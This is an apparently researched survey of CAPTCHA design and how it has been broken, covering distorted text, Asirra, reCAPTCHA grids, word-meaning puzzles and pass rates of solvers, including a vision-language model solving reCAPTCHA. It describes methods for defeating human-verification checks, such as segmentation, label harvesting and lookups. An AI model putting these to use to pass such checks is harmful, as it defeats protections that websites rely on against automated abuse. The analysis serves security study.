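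In 2004 another group estimated the distortion in each EZ-Gimpy picture and reversed it, which raised the pass rate to 99%. That August, Yahoo switched to random strings of letters and digits with connected lines and arcs. Chellapilla and Simard's solver passed this second version 45.7% of the time, more often than it passed the first.

Microsoft's arcs lasted longer. The company had used versions of its puzzle since 2002 and wanted programs to pass less than once in 10,000 tries. In 2008, Yan and El Ahmad's *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* showed that a simple program could segment more than 90% of the pictures, in about 80 milliseconds each. Without access to Microsoft's code, they designed the program by studying 100 pictures from the company's website, then tested it on 500 new ones.

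Their program split each picture wherever a column contained no ink, then treated every connected patch of ink as a separate object. It then had to tell arcs from characters. Thick arcs usually contained fewer pixels than characters and lay closer to the edge of the picture, and unlike A, B, 6 and 8, they never enclosed a loop. Arcs that crossed the text would have been much harder for the program to separate from it, but people would have struggled too.

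Yan and El Ahmad estimated that an attacker could pass about 60% of the time, which is consistent with segmenting 90% of pictures and reading each of eight characters with 95% accuracy. They based the estimate on earlier work and didn't run a recognition program on the results. They told Microsoft about the attack in September 2007 and, at the company's request, kept it confidential until the following April.

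Some breaks took less work. Yan and El Ahmad had earlier beaten several other schemes nearly 100% of the time by counting the pixels in each character. This worked because the distortion moved pixels around but left each letter with a characteristic number of them.

By 2011 a general tool called Decaptcha could pass 13 of 15 schemes from popular websites at least 1% of the time. It never passed Google's scheme or reCAPTCHA, which both ran their letters together. The original reCAPTCHA showed two distorted words from scanned books. One had a known answer, and character recognition programs had failed to read the other, so reCAPTCHA used visitors to read it. If a visitor got the known word right, the system treated their answer for the unknown one as correct too.

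Decaptcha segmented the text before recognizing the characters, so a wrong cut ruined the recognition that followed. A solver from 2014 did both at once, so it could judge a cut by whether the pieces on either side looked like characters, and compare readings such as VV and W before choosing one. Ten years earlier, Chellapilla and Simard had proposed a similar method, which ran a recognizer at every position and chose the most probable combination of characters, but they had no results for it.

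Using the same settings throughout, the 2014 solver passed 22% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from 2013, 51% of eBay's, 28% of Wikipedia's and 5% of Yahoo's. Designers could no longer count on crowding letters together to stop the solver, or on a new style of clutter to force attackers to write a new segmentation program.

Google also abandoned segmentation as a separate step. To read house numbers in Street View photographs, it had built a deep neural network, one with many layers, that took in the whole picture and produced the whole number. According to Guerar and colleagues, Google announced in 2014 that its technology could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and moved reCAPTCHA towards judging how visitors behave.

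Solvers in general were improving more slowly than the jump from 22% to 99.8% in about a year suggests. The two figures may come from different sets of puzzles, and Google ran reCAPTCHA, so it had far more examples to learn from than an outside attacker. But Google had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own product, and it changed the product in response.

In 2017 the company Vicarious showed that a solver could learn from far fewer examples. Its recursive cortical network solved reCAPTCHA's distorted text about two thirds of the time. The program represents a letter as an outline and a surface, and can interpret overlapping shapes as one letter partly hidden behind another. Like a child, it can learn a letter from a few clean examples and still recognize it among crowded letters.

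### The generator trains its own solver

Gimpy's designers had published its code, as their definition of a CAPTCHA required. Mori and Malik pointed out that this gave them "a practically infinite set of test images". They needed few of these for training, because their first program learned its letters from 26 clean pictures. The same code is much more useful for training a neural network.

A neural network learns by adjusting itself when it gets an example wrong, so it needs many examples with correct answers. A text generator makes each picture from known text, so at 300 pictures a second it can produce 110,000 labelled examples in about six minutes. Chellapilla and Simard took their pictures from live websites and had to label 2,500 by hand for each scheme, which would take about seven hours at ten seconds a picture.

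The generator places every character and draws every arc, so along with the string it can record where each character begins and which pixels belong to the clutter. It can also save a clean copy of the picture with the distorted one. This data can train a solver to do segmentation, for which labelling by hand is especially slow.

Unlimited examples aren't always enough to train a network. Anyone can multiply random primes to get as many products with known factors as they like, but nobody has trained a network to factor large numbers this way. Changing one digit of a product changes its factors completely, so one example helps very little with the next. In distorted text, by contrast, a K bent slightly more is still a K, and a network that has seen thousands of bent Ks can usually read a new one. People can read distorted text for the same reason, so it is difficult to remove the pattern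 that networks learn without also removing the one that people use.

Hiding the code gives limited protection, because an attacker can imitate the generator. One way is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes imitation puzzles and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. As the second improves, the first has to make more convincing imitations. The attacker chose the text in the imitations, so they know the answers. In 2018 researchers used this approach to train solvers on large numbers of imitations, then refined the solvers with only about 500 real puzzles from each scheme. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *COGNITION* that solvers of this type cope better with noisy and varied designs.

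Learning also made redesigning a CAPTCHA less useful. In 2004 Chellapilla and Simard expected new fonts, distortions or arcs to create extensive work for an attacker, because someone had to write a segmentation program for each scheme. If the solver learns segmentation too, the attacker can make new training pictures and retrain it. The designer has to check that people can still read the new version.

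### Vision-language models

A vision-language model may not even need this training, because it has already learned to read from a wide range of pictures and text. Wang and colleagues tested such models on 18 kinds of visual puzzle, but none used distorted text.

In June 2025, Wu, Xue and colleagues reported tests on distorted text in *MCA-Bench*. They used a version of Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which was small even then. They trained a separate add-on for each kind of puzzle, using about 4,800 examples, and tested each on 200 more. Three of the kinds involved distorted characters.

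| Puzzle | Model's pass rate | Human pass rate | Human minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted word | 98.5% | 84% | −14.5 points |
| Arithmetic in distorted characters | 69.5% | 98% | 28.5 points |
| Classic distorted characters | 32% | 92% | 60 points |

On distorted words, the model did better than people, so repeating the puzzle wouldn't help a website.

The other two rows look more encouraging. In the arithmetic puzzle, the visitor reads a short sum and gives the result. The same base model passed 98.5% of arithmetic questions in ordinary text, so reading the characters was probably harder for it than doing the sums. Image size may partly explain the differences between rows. The distorted-word images were 800 by 200 pixels, while the classic character images were 160 by 60 and the arithmetic images 130 by 48. A model trained on a lot of text may also be better at completing a partly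 legible word than a string of unrelated characters.

A program that scores 32% may still read most characters correctly. If each puzzle had six characters, that score would correspond to reading about 83% of the characters correctly, and a modest improvement to 95% would raise the pass rate to 74%.

A success gap, in the sense used earlier, compares people with the best program available, so the 60-point difference isn't one. Instead of a small general-purpose model from 2025, an attacker could use a larger one, or train a specialised network on far more than 4,800 pictures, as researchers had been doing for years. Even the small model could be good enough to get into a site that gives a new puzzle after each failure, since a program with a 32% pass rate has about a 69% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

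## Picture-choosing puzzles, whose answers come from human labels

With clear photographs, the generator can't start from the answer as it does with distorted text, so it has to rely on human labels.

In 2004, von Ahn and colleagues described a problem with puzzles whose answers come from labelled pictures. In the simplest version of PIX, the program picks an object such as a horse, a table or a flower, takes six photographs of it from a labelled database and asks what they show. This isn't a CAPTCHA by their own definition, because the database has to be public and a solver can look up the photographs and read off the label without recognizing anything. To prevent this, they proposed distorting each photograph at random before showing it, so that it no longer matches the copy in the database.

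Microsoft and Google later built picture puzzles that used mostly clear photographs and kept the labels secret. Such a puzzle works only while attackers don't have the labels, new photographs arrive faster than attackers can label the old ones, and people recognize ordinary objects better than programs do.

### Cats and dogs

Microsoft's puzzle, Asirra, showed twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out the cats. It needed a huge number of labels. At five seconds a photograph, one person would need about 4,200 hours to label three million, or two years of full-time work. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), in *Asirra*, got that many labeled photographs from Petfinder.com, a site that finds homes for animals, in exchange for displaying an "adopt me" link under each one. People at thousands of American animal shelters had already sorted the cats from the dogs, according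 to the notes on the data at Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and AI models.

In Microsoft's tests, people solved the puzzle within 30 seconds 99.6% of the time. Each of the 12 photographs has two possible answers, so random guessing succeeds 1 time in 4,096 (2^12). As with distorted characters, every answer must be right, so accuracy *r* on each photograph gives a pass rate of about *r*^12.

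| Accuracy on one photograph | Pass rate on twelve |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 82.7% | 10% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

In an informal poll some years earlier, computer vision experts thought even 60% accuracy would be difficult to beat without a major advance. Elson and colleagues expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving Asirra. That is lower than the chance of guessing a single puzzle correctly, so the estimate presumably assumes some extra protection beyond the puzzle itself.

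Within months, Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, reported a classifier that told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy. It learned from labelled examples, using only colours and textures. It passed twelve-photograph puzzles 10.3% of the time, about 420 times as often as random guessing would.

Golle still thought sites could use Asirra safely if they added safeguards, such as limits on repeated attempts. But Golle also found that Asirra's partial credit for near misses weakened it. A program that classifies 82.7% of photographs correctly gets at least eleven right about 36% of the time, so a site that simply accepted one mistake would more than triple the program's pass rate.

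Kaggle, a site that runs machine learning competitions, eventually released part of the labeled collection to anyone who wanted to test a program against Asirra. The copy at Hugging Face has 23,410 photographs, less than 1% of the three million, so a solver that looked photographs up in it would almost never find all twelve. But the photographs are very useful for training, because a classifier can recognize an animal after training on pictures of similar ones.

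### Pictures that belong together

Vikram (2011), in *Using Novel Image-based Interactional Proofs and Source Randomization*, argued that Asirra was weak because it required only recognition. In Vikram's alternative, SEMAGE ("semantically matching images"), the solver chooses pictures that are related in meaning, such as a printer and paper, or a wooden chair, a log and a matchstick. The solver would have to recognize each picture and then work out how they relate.

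Vikram built a simpler version, which showed six pictures of animals. Two were of the same species, one a photograph and the other a cartoon. In a study, 174 students were each asked to try five puzzles of each type, and 94% of attempts at SEMAGE were correct, compared with 91% for Asirra. SEMAGE took 11.6 seconds on average and Asirra 17.4, though Asirra had twice as many pictures to check. The 91% is well below Microsoft's own figure of 99.6%, so the human pass rate depended on the test conditions.

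There are 15 ways to choose two pictures from six, so a random guess solves a SEMAGE puzzle 6.7% of the time. Requiring three puzzles in a row would lower that rate to 1 in 3,375, close to Asirra's. If each attempt were independent, people would pass all three about 83% of the time and take 35 seconds.

Vikram didn't run a solver against SEMAGE, so its success gap is unknown. But in the animal version, the relation adds very little security. The generator stores one label for each picture, and two pictures match when their labels are the same, so a solver that can name the animals just needs to find the name that appears twice.

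A program only has to name the two matching animals, not all six. With 82.7% accuracy per picture, it would name both correctly about 68% of the time. The same accuracy gave Golle a 10% pass rate on Asirra. However, naming one species among many is harder than telling cats from dogs, and cartoons made it harder still in 2011. Vikram also added random shapes and colour changes to the pictures, so some of the protection came from distortion.

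Connecting the printer and the paper does require more than matching labels, because their labels differ. But the generator can't work out the connection either, so someone has to record it in advance, and that record becomes another label to keep secret. People may also disagree about the answer when the relation is loose. Vikram's rule was that the narrowest relation determines the answer, but the study didn't test whether people would find that relation.

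In 2016 Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *I Am Robot*, suggested a similar puzzle, in which visitors would group a tennis ball, a racket and a court. They recommended it only as a temporary measure. (Finding the unsafe kitchen also depends on how objects relate, and a later section covers it.)

### Google's picture grids

Google released reCAPTCHA v2 in 2014. Visitors whom Google trusts only tick a box, and the rest get a picture puzzle. Early puzzles showed a sample picture, often of food, and nine candidates to compare with it. Later ones mostly use street scenes. The visitor sees either nine separate photographs or one photograph cut into sixteen squares, and clicks each one that contains, say, a bus.

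Google seems to have obtained some of its labels from visitors. Sivakorn and colleagues occasionally passed a puzzle with two right choices and two wrong ones. They suspected that Google was mixing photographs whose contents it knew with others it was unsure about, as the original reCAPTCHA had done with words. *Creation of Value*, a copy of Google's old reCAPTCHA page, describes puzzle-solving as a way to annotate images and build machine learning datasets.

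Labels collected this way cost Google little, but collecting them makes the puzzle less secure, since a photograph with no known answer can't be used to reject anyone. If three of nine photographs are unknown, the chance of passing by guessing rises from 1 in 512 to 1 in 64. Accepting imperfect answers also makes guessing easier. In 2016 most puzzles had two right answers among nine candidates, and Google accepted one extra choice. A program that picked three at random would pass 1 time in 12, compared with 1 in 36 if it had to pick exactly the right two.

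Sivakorn and colleagues built a solver that used an online service to tag each picture with words, then compared the tags with the word in the puzzle. It passed 70.78% of 2,235 live Google puzzles, taking about 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of 200 similar Facebook puzzles. They thought Facebook's puzzles were easier partly because the wrong pictures were unrelated to the right ones, whereas Google might show nine kinds of food.

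The PIX lookup problem appeared here too. Among 700 puzzles, six pairs were identical, and one picture served as the sample 92 times. Sivakorn and colleagues labelled 3,000 pictures by hand and had the solver check new puzzles against them. The solver found 1,515 of the sample pictures but only 385 of roughly 20,000 candidates. The lookup therefore mainly helped it identify what to search for, and it chose most of the matching pictures by recognising their content. Recognition was also easier because ten kinds of object accounted for over 91% of the puzzles.

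For comparison, they sent the 700 puzzles to a human solving service that charged $2 per 1,000. Its workers passed 321, or about 46%, and failed 88 of the rest because they ran out of time.

Google changed the puzzles after Sivakorn and colleagues reported their results. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) found that the changes had made earlier classifiers ineffective, but that an object detector, which locates each object in a picture, passed 83.25% of the new puzzles. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) compiles figures showing that people passed 81% of picture puzzles in one study and 93% in another, while the best program passed 85%.

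### What the 100% result measured

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of Google's CAPTCHAs. They counted a run as a success if Google eventually let the program through, however many puzzles that took. In the final setup, the program needed 2.71 puzzles on average and never more than eight.

The program's classifier chose the right label out of thirteen for 82.4% of photographs. At that accuracy, nine independent decisions would all be right only about 18% of the time. The program probably did better than that on a grid, since deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is easier than picking among thirteen labels. In the sixteen-square puzzles, the program skipped four kinds of object that its software hadn't learned to find.

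Each setup had between 50 and 100 runs, all on Google's demonstration page. A program with a true failure rate of about 3% could still pass 100 runs in a row. In an earlier setup, the program got stuck on its 21st run and still hadn't passed after about 200 puzzles. The final setup also used a real person's browsing history, which reduced the average number of puzzles from 8.38 to 2.71. So the 100% pass rate measured Google's whole decision about whether to trust a visitor, which depended only partly on reading pictures.

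Plesner and colleagues compared the program with one person, who needed 3.50 puzzles on average. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Google mostly gave the person a different kind of grid, so the experiment can't establish that the program recognized objects as well as people do. But the program did get past the test, which is what matters to a website's operator.

### Results from September 2026

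Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, removed one of these doubts by starting every session in a new browser with no history. They used two free models that run on an ordinary laptop and did not train them on the puzzles. The models passed 463 of 500 live sessions (92.6%).

They also tested accuracy on single puzzles they had collected from websites, and tried Anthropic's vision-language model Claude Sonnet 5 on 200 puzzles of each type.

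| Puzzle | Free models | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate photographs | 58% | 95.5% |
| One photograph in sixteen squares | 43.5% | 50.5% |

The free models did much better in live sessions than on single puzzles because they had up to 20 tries per session. Google's grading is also more lenient than the researchers', which required every square to match their answer key. For example, Google may accept a square that contains only the motorcycle's rider.

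The 50.5% is weak evidence that the sixteen-square puzzle is still hard for programs, because most of Claude's errors involved one to three squares at the edge of an object, where it isn't obvious whether a sliver of wheel counts. The answer key was one reading of these cases, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb didn't measure how often other people would agree with it, so there is no human pass rate to compare. The free models got through 88.4% of live sessions made up entirely of sixteen-square puzzles, though there were only 43 such sessions. They got through 99.5% of the 218 sessions that used only separate photographs.

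Claude was too slow for many live sessions, which expire after about two minutes. It took an average of 38 seconds and cost about 15 cents on separate photographs, compared with 84 seconds and about 27 cents on the sixteen squares. The free models took less than a second.

### The price of new labels

Secret labels were never very expensive to copy. Suppose an attacker had paid people $2 per 1,000 puzzles to solve Asirra and kept their answers. If Asirra chose its photographs at random, about 1.15 million puzzles would have covered 99% of its three million photographs, for roughly $2,300. Some answers would have been wrong, and a site could have noticed so many requests, but the sum is small compared with the cost of two years of labelling.

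A designer can get more pictures out of each label. *Sketcha*, by Ross, Halderman and Finkelstein, makes line drawings of 3D models from random viewpoints and asks visitors to turn the drawings upright. One model can yield many drawings, so a copied drawing is of little use. The puzzle still depends on people being better than programs at seeing what a drawing shows.

CAPTCHA designers also used to be able to gain time by adding new kinds of object. Plesner and colleagues' classifier could recognise only thirteen kinds, and Sivakorn and Gottlieb found that Google was still using thirteen in 2026. Bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars made up over 76% of the puzzles. But CLIP, the free model Sivakorn and Gottlieb used for separate photographs, was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text and can look for any object that someone names. If Google added wheelbarrows, it would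 need labelled photographs of them, while an attacker would only have to give CLIP the word "wheelbarrow".

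## Word-meaning puzzles, such as matching nouns to adjectives

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues left text-only CAPTCHAs, which don't involve recognizing images or sounds, as an open problem. They thought the main obstacle was that programs could generate text about as well as they could understand it.

A program can make a distorted-text puzzle without being able to solve it, because bending letters doesn't require being able to read. But to write a puzzle about meaning, a program has to produce something that makes sense to people and identify the right answer. A program that can do both can usually solve the puzzle too.

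Their secret-book test, described earlier, avoids part of this problem because the site takes its sensible paragraphs from the book and needs a text generator only for the senseless ones. The test works only while the generator writes badly and solvers have trouble telling its paragraphs from the book's.

Von Ahn and colleagues observed that the best programs for generating sensible paragraphs and for judging whether paragraphs make sense are usually closely related. A program that can judge paragraphs can generate them by making many drafts and keeping one that passes. A program that generates text word by word can also judge it, because it estimates how likely each next word is, and a paragraph full of unlikely words is probably nonsense. Language models now write sensible paragraphs, so a site that used the best generator would have no senseless ones to show. It could use an old, bad generator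 instead, but a modern model would easily spot the nonsense.

Researchers were looking for text-only puzzles before 2003. Baird and Popat list the feasibility of such puzzles among the topics of a January 2002 workshop, and Brighten Godfrey was working on text-based algorithms around that time. In 2004, von Ahn and colleagues still called a text-only puzzle an "important open problem", because some web users can neither see nor hear.

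### Four nouns and four adjectives

Suppose the nouns are "ice", "lemon", "feather" and "brick", and the adjectives are "sour", "heavy", "cold" and "light". There are 24 ways to pair them, so a random guess would be right about 4.2% of the time. With six nouns and six adjectives, that would fall to about 0.14%, but the puzzle would take longer to read.

The generator needs a table of true pairs, such as lemon and sour, and data on which other pairs are false. If it put ice–cold and snow–slippery in the same puzzle, a visitor could reasonably answer ice–slippery and snow–cold, and the generator would mark that answer wrong.

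A solver can match nouns to adjectives without understanding them by counting how often each pair occurs in the same sentence and comparing the result with chance. Suppose "sour" occurs in one sentence in 10,000 and "lemon" in one in 20,000. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in about one sentence in 200 million. If they actually occur together in one in a million, that is 200 times as often as chance would predict.

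The solver can turn these ratios into scores for all sixteen pairs. The scores below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | sour | heavy | cold | light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| lemon | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| feather | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| brick | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

It then adds up the four scores for each of the 24 orderings and picks the ordering with the highest total. The correct ordering scores 9 + 9 + 8 + 4 = 30, and the next best scores 24.

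The solver gets this right even though its scores for "brick" are misleading. People write about light brick walls but rarely mention that a brick is heavy, because everyone knows it. On its own, "brick" would be matched with "light". But that would leave "feather" with "heavy", which lowers the total score. Using each adjective only once makes guessing harder, but it also lets a solver correct its mistakes.

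A language model can skip the counting and answer from the instructions. It can also work out that "light" refers to weight here, since "heavy" is one of the other options.

Even an attacker with no such program could copy the table by paying people to solve puzzles. If the table has 5,000 pairs and each puzzle shows four at random, the chance that a given pair hasn't appeared after 3,000 puzzles is (1 − 4/5,000)^3,000, or about 9%, so about 91% of the pairs will have appeared. The solving service mentioned earlier charges $2 per 1,000 puzzles, so all 3,000 would cost $6.

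If their answers were right, the attacker would know all four pairs in about 68% of new puzzles. In another 27% they would know three, and the fourth would follow by elimination. Looking up pairs would therefore solve roughly 96% of new puzzles.

Blum said in an interview reported in Robinson's (2002) *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?* that solving many puzzles reveals information about the database, so a designer might as well publish the database and rely on the puzzle itself for all the difficulty. If the designer of this puzzle published the table of pairs, the puzzle would no longer be difficult.

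Nobody appears to have published a test of this exact puzzle on both people and current language models, so the difference in their success rates is unknown. People are very unlikely to do much better, because a current language model can write a table of nouns and fitting adjectives when asked, and can then use that table to solve the puzzle.

### Puzzles with a stored answer

Richard Bergmair and Stefan Katzenbeisser proposed a text-only puzzle in 2004. As Bergmair explains in *Richard Bergmair's Publications*, it relied on words having different meanings in different contexts. This might be hard for a program. For example, "pale" can replace "light" in "a light brick wall" but not in "a light feather", and a program that only has a thesaurus can't tell the difference.

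The generator has the same problem, so people would have to label the sentences first.

*SemCAPTCHA* (Łupkowski and Urbański, 2008) combines meaning with distortion by showing three animal names in a distorted picture and having the user pick the one that doesn't belong. In the Polish example, the words mean "duck", "cuckoo" and "cow", and the answer is "cow" because the other two are birds. Just before the picture appears, a related word such as "milk" flashes for about 70 milliseconds to help people find the cow. The generator would draw on a list of 500 names grouped into mammals, birds, reptiles and so on.

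In their experiment, 64 students tried ten puzzles each and got 537 of the 640 right, or 84%. Half the students saw the flashed words, which made them faster but not significantly more accurate. The pass rate was 52% on the first puzzle but 97% on four of the others. Since the puzzles used different distortions, some errors may have come from misreading a word rather than not knowing its meaning.

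A random click passes a third of the time. Requiring five correct answers in a row would reduce this to 0.4%, but people would pass only about 42% of the time if their answers were independent of each other.

Łupkowski and Urbański tested the puzzle's security by giving the pictures to three character recognition programs, the best of which read 13% of the words. They didn't test whether a program that could read the words would find the odd one out. To do that, the program would need only a list of animals sorted into groups, which the generator also uses.

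*Assocaptcha* (2008) asked people to find associations between related concepts. It claimed "orders of magnitude greater security" than conventional puzzles and reported that preliminary tests had confirmed user acceptance. But a program can measure associations between words by counting how often they occur together in text. A designer could choose pairs that rarely occur together, but people would probably find many of these harder too.

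MIT Media Lab's *Commonsense CAPTCHA* asked common-sense questions. Its designers wanted a test that people with impaired vision could use and whose answers would help check databases of common-sense facts. These two aims conflict, as they did in Google's picture grids.

### The puzzle that accepted "make"

By 2010 hundreds of websites were using Egglue, a CAPTCHA with no distortion. It showed visitors two sentences with missing verbs, such as "Stopwatches can … numbers", and they had to fill in verbs that made sense. Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Hernandez-Castro tried several ways of answering these puzzles in *On the Strength of Egglue and Other Logic CAPTCHAs* (2011).

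| Strategy | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Search the web for a verb that fits | 50.8% |
| Search the web, and use a common verb if that fails | 68.7% |
| Choose at random from the 20 most common English verbs | 73.5% |
| Choose at random from "be", "have" and "do" | 79% |
| Always answer "make" | 96.5% |

The less the programs analyzed the meaning of the sentences, the better they did. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues began with web searches because they expected the puzzle to require some knowledge. They noticed the flaw when Egglue accepted answers containing three question marks, which their program had entered when it found no verb.

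Some of the leniency was bad marking. Egglue accepted answers that included "Knives can bit bits" and rejected others that included "Spanners can tighten nuts". But open questions are also hard to mark well. For example, notebooks can hold, store, record, organize or lose information, so a puzzle generator would need a complete list of acceptable verbs to avoid rejecting people unfairly. A matching puzzle avoids this problem by offering a few fixed choices, but a random guess is then much more likely to pass.

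Even with better marking, Egglue wouldn't have stayed secure for long. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues found only 710 different clues (the words before and after the missing verb) across 6,000 puzzles. Most came from mechanics, electronics and other kinds of engineering, and the ten most common made up 11% of all appearances.

Other sites had even fewer questions. A forum for phone developers used 22 prewritten ones, and a software help site used eight. TextCaptcha claimed to have more than 180 million, which it generated from a few types of question and a list of facts such as "white is a colour". Several programs beat it anyway, including one that used an ordinary question-answering tool.

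The 180 million questions offered little protection because most of them differed only in which words filled the gaps in a template. The task stayed the same, so a program that could pick a colour out of one list could do so with every other list. Distortion, by contrast, produces variety that a solver has to undo.

Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also considered questions about the page the visitor is reading. A blogger writing about Charles Darwin's school years might ask which brother went to Edinburgh University with him. Every post allows a new question, and the blogger already knows the answer. But the answer is a word in the post, so a program could try words from it until one worked. The team concluded that no existing logic or semantic puzzle was strong enough to use, and recommended that researchers stop trying to design such puzzles.

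### Puzzles built from public databases

Two later designs were meant to remove the need to write questions by hand. Yu and Riedl's design, in *Automatic Generation of Game-based CAPTCHAs*, came closest to the noun-adjective puzzle, but visitors match objects with their parts. In their example, the visitor sees a bicycle, a laptop and six balloons labelled "screen", "touchpad", "sprocket", "seat", "ball bearing" and "valve". The visitor drags each balloon over the object it belongs to and pops it, or leaves it floating if it belongs to neither.

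The answers come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts built by many contributors. It lists a screen as part of a laptop and a seat as part of a bicycle, but it doesn't connect ball bearings or valves with either object. The generator includes ball bearings and valves to collect new facts from visitors. It chooses them because ConceptNet lists them as parts of a machine, and an algorithm has rated a machine as similar to a bicycle. If enough people who pass the test put the valve on the bicycle, the generator adds that fact to its database.

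Only four of the balloons therefore count towards the result. A program that drops each balloon on one of the two objects at random gets all four right 6.25% of the time (1 in 16). Yu and Riedl also suggest accepting three out of four, which would raise the program's pass rate to 31%.

The puzzle designers tried to prevent ambiguity by choosing two objects that are far apart in ConceptNet. A bicycle and a motorcycle would be a poor choice, because both have seats but the database might list a seat for only one of them. But choosing unrelated objects also helps a solver, since their parts tend to occur in different kinds of text.

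Yu and Riedl acknowledge that a program could look up the relations online, so they recommend that commercial services use a private database. They argue that no public collection of common sense is complete, so a private one would contain some facts that attackers couldn't look up. This argument was reasonable when the public alternative was ConceptNet, but a language model has learned from far more text and can often infer a relation that nobody has recorded. Yu and Riedl didn't test the puzzle on people or programs.

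Roys (2015), in *A novel probabilistic language-based CAPTCHA system*, disagreed with the advice to give up on language. Roys pointed out that programs were also getting steadily better at reading distorted text, and that this hadn't made designers abandon it. Roys argued that designers should look for areas where people were much better than programs and the gap was narrowing slowly, and considered natural language one of these.

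In Roys's puzzle, the visitor sees three phrases at the corners of a triangle and clicks inside it, closer to the phrases that were most likely written by a human. One is an example phrase from WordNet, a public database of word meanings. Another consists of random words. The third is usually an altered WordNet phrase whose quality the system is measuring.

The click gives each phrase a share of the visitor's confidence, and the shares add up to 1. If the real phrase gets *m* and the random one gets *r*, the score is

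*Q* = e^*m* − e^(10*r*).

Clicking the real phrase's corner scores about 1.7, clicking the random phrase's corner scores about −22,000, and choosing the third phrase scores zero. The system adds up the scores from successive puzzles until the visitor passes or fails, so a visitor can pass despite some doubt but hardly ever after confidently choosing a random phrase.

In more than 20 sessions with people, nobody failed, and people needed 1.2 puzzles on average. Even if the sessions were independent, no failures in 20 sessions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Random clicking passed 0.9% of 1,000 sessions. This is above a suggested limit of 0.6%, although Roys says it easily meets that limit.

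Random clicking is also a weak attack. WordNet is public, so an attacker can search it for the real phrase, and Roys recognized that search engines might help attackers too. Visitors can gradually add new phrases to the collection, but a solver that can tell meaningful English from random words doesn't need to have seen a phrase before.

### Sentences that defeat simple association

Counting words doesn't solve every puzzle about meaning. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" means the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Almost all the words are the same in both versions, so their associations give a solver little help. Sentences like these are called Winograd sentences, and the researcher Nicos Isaak has worked on using them as CAPTCHAs.

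Random guessing between two possible answers is right 50% of the time. Requiring correct answers to ten sentences in a row would lower the success rate to about 0.1%. If people answered each sentence correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would pass all ten about 60% of the time.

These sentences were a serious obstacle for programs until language models improved. By 2019 one model could answer about 90% of a standard collection, so it would pass ten in a row about 35% of the time. That rate isn't much worse than people's, and is much too high for a CAPTCHA. People had to write the sentences carefully by hand, so the collection had fewer than 300, and an attacker could have copied the answers without using a model.

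### Accessibility and lived experience

A text puzzle that programs couldn't solve would still help people whom other CAPTCHAs exclude, because software can read text aloud or send it to a braille display. Picture puzzles exclude many blind people, and those who are also deaf can't use a sound puzzle instead. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), from the web standards organization W3C, reviews alternatives to the usual distorted picture.

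A solver can also process the same legible text directly, without recognizing characters or finding objects. Roys suggested making phrases harder for programs by misspelling words, rearranging them or using abbreviations such as "i c u" for "I see you". But a screen reader would read many of these badly, so blind users would lose much of the benefit. These changes might not work for long either, since attackers could train solvers on them, as they did with distorted text.

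Word puzzles also exclude different people than other CAPTCHAs do. They are harder for visitors still learning the language, who may know that lemons are sour but not know the English word "sour". Common-knowledge questions can also be a barrier for people with intellectual disabilities.

A language model can learn to match "lemon" with "sour" from text, because people have often written about how lemons taste. This weakens another argument for these puzzles, that people know about lemons from tasting them while a model has only processed data about them. The generator receives only the pair of words, so it can't detect how a visitor arrived at the answer.

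The designer could ask about experiences that people seldom describe, such as whether biting into a crisp makes more noise than closing a paperback. People may well do better than models on some questions like this. But most people have to agree on the answer, and people are most likely to have written about experiences that are widely shared. The generator has no such experiences either, so people would have to supply the answers, and attackers could collect them.

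Blum told Robinson that he didn't believe there was any intellectual task that people could do and computers could not. In his view, a puzzle about meaning would at best be useful until programs could solve it.

### New metaphors and puzzles written by models

*Are there any reliable CAPTCHAs?*, a competition on the forum LessWrong, asked for a puzzle that would last longer. At least 90% of internet users must be able to solve it within a minute, and a malicious developer with a few days and unlimited tries must not be able to write a program that solves it.

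The suggestions included counting the money in a photograph of overlapping notes and coins, spotting a time traveller in an old scene, and recognizing a coloured solid after rotation. One commenter jokingly proposed a test of human values that a program would have to understand to pass. Another replied that an AI could understand those values well enough to pass without sharing them.

The commenter who proposed rotating solids favored geometry puzzles over common-sense questions because a program can make and mark any number of geometry puzzles, while hand-made common-sense questions are "vulnerable to simple dataset lookup". The table of 5,000 pairs has the same weakness, since a solver that has already seen a question with its answer doesn't need to understand it.

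A site could keep attackers from looking up answers by never using a question twice, but writing enough questions takes too much work. If a person needs one minute to write a question, serving 10,000 visitors a day would take about 167 hours of writing daily. A visitor, or a worker paid by an attacker, might answer each question in ten seconds.

New metaphors have this problem too, and people can interpret the same one differently. A poet might call an apology "a wet match", and the visitor might have to choose whether the apology was useless, cold or dangerous. The phrase might not be in a model's training data. But the metaphors that nearly everyone understands in the same way usually rely on familiar facts, such as that wet matches don't light, and a model can use those facts too.

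Language models can easily write new questions by answer-first generation. For example, the generator might choose "suitcase" at random and ask a model for a short story that implies, but doesn't state, that the suitcase is the object that is too small. Every visitor could get a different story, so a table of old answers would be useless. Unlike the other designs, this one gives a generator an unlimited supply of new puzzles with a stored answer for each.

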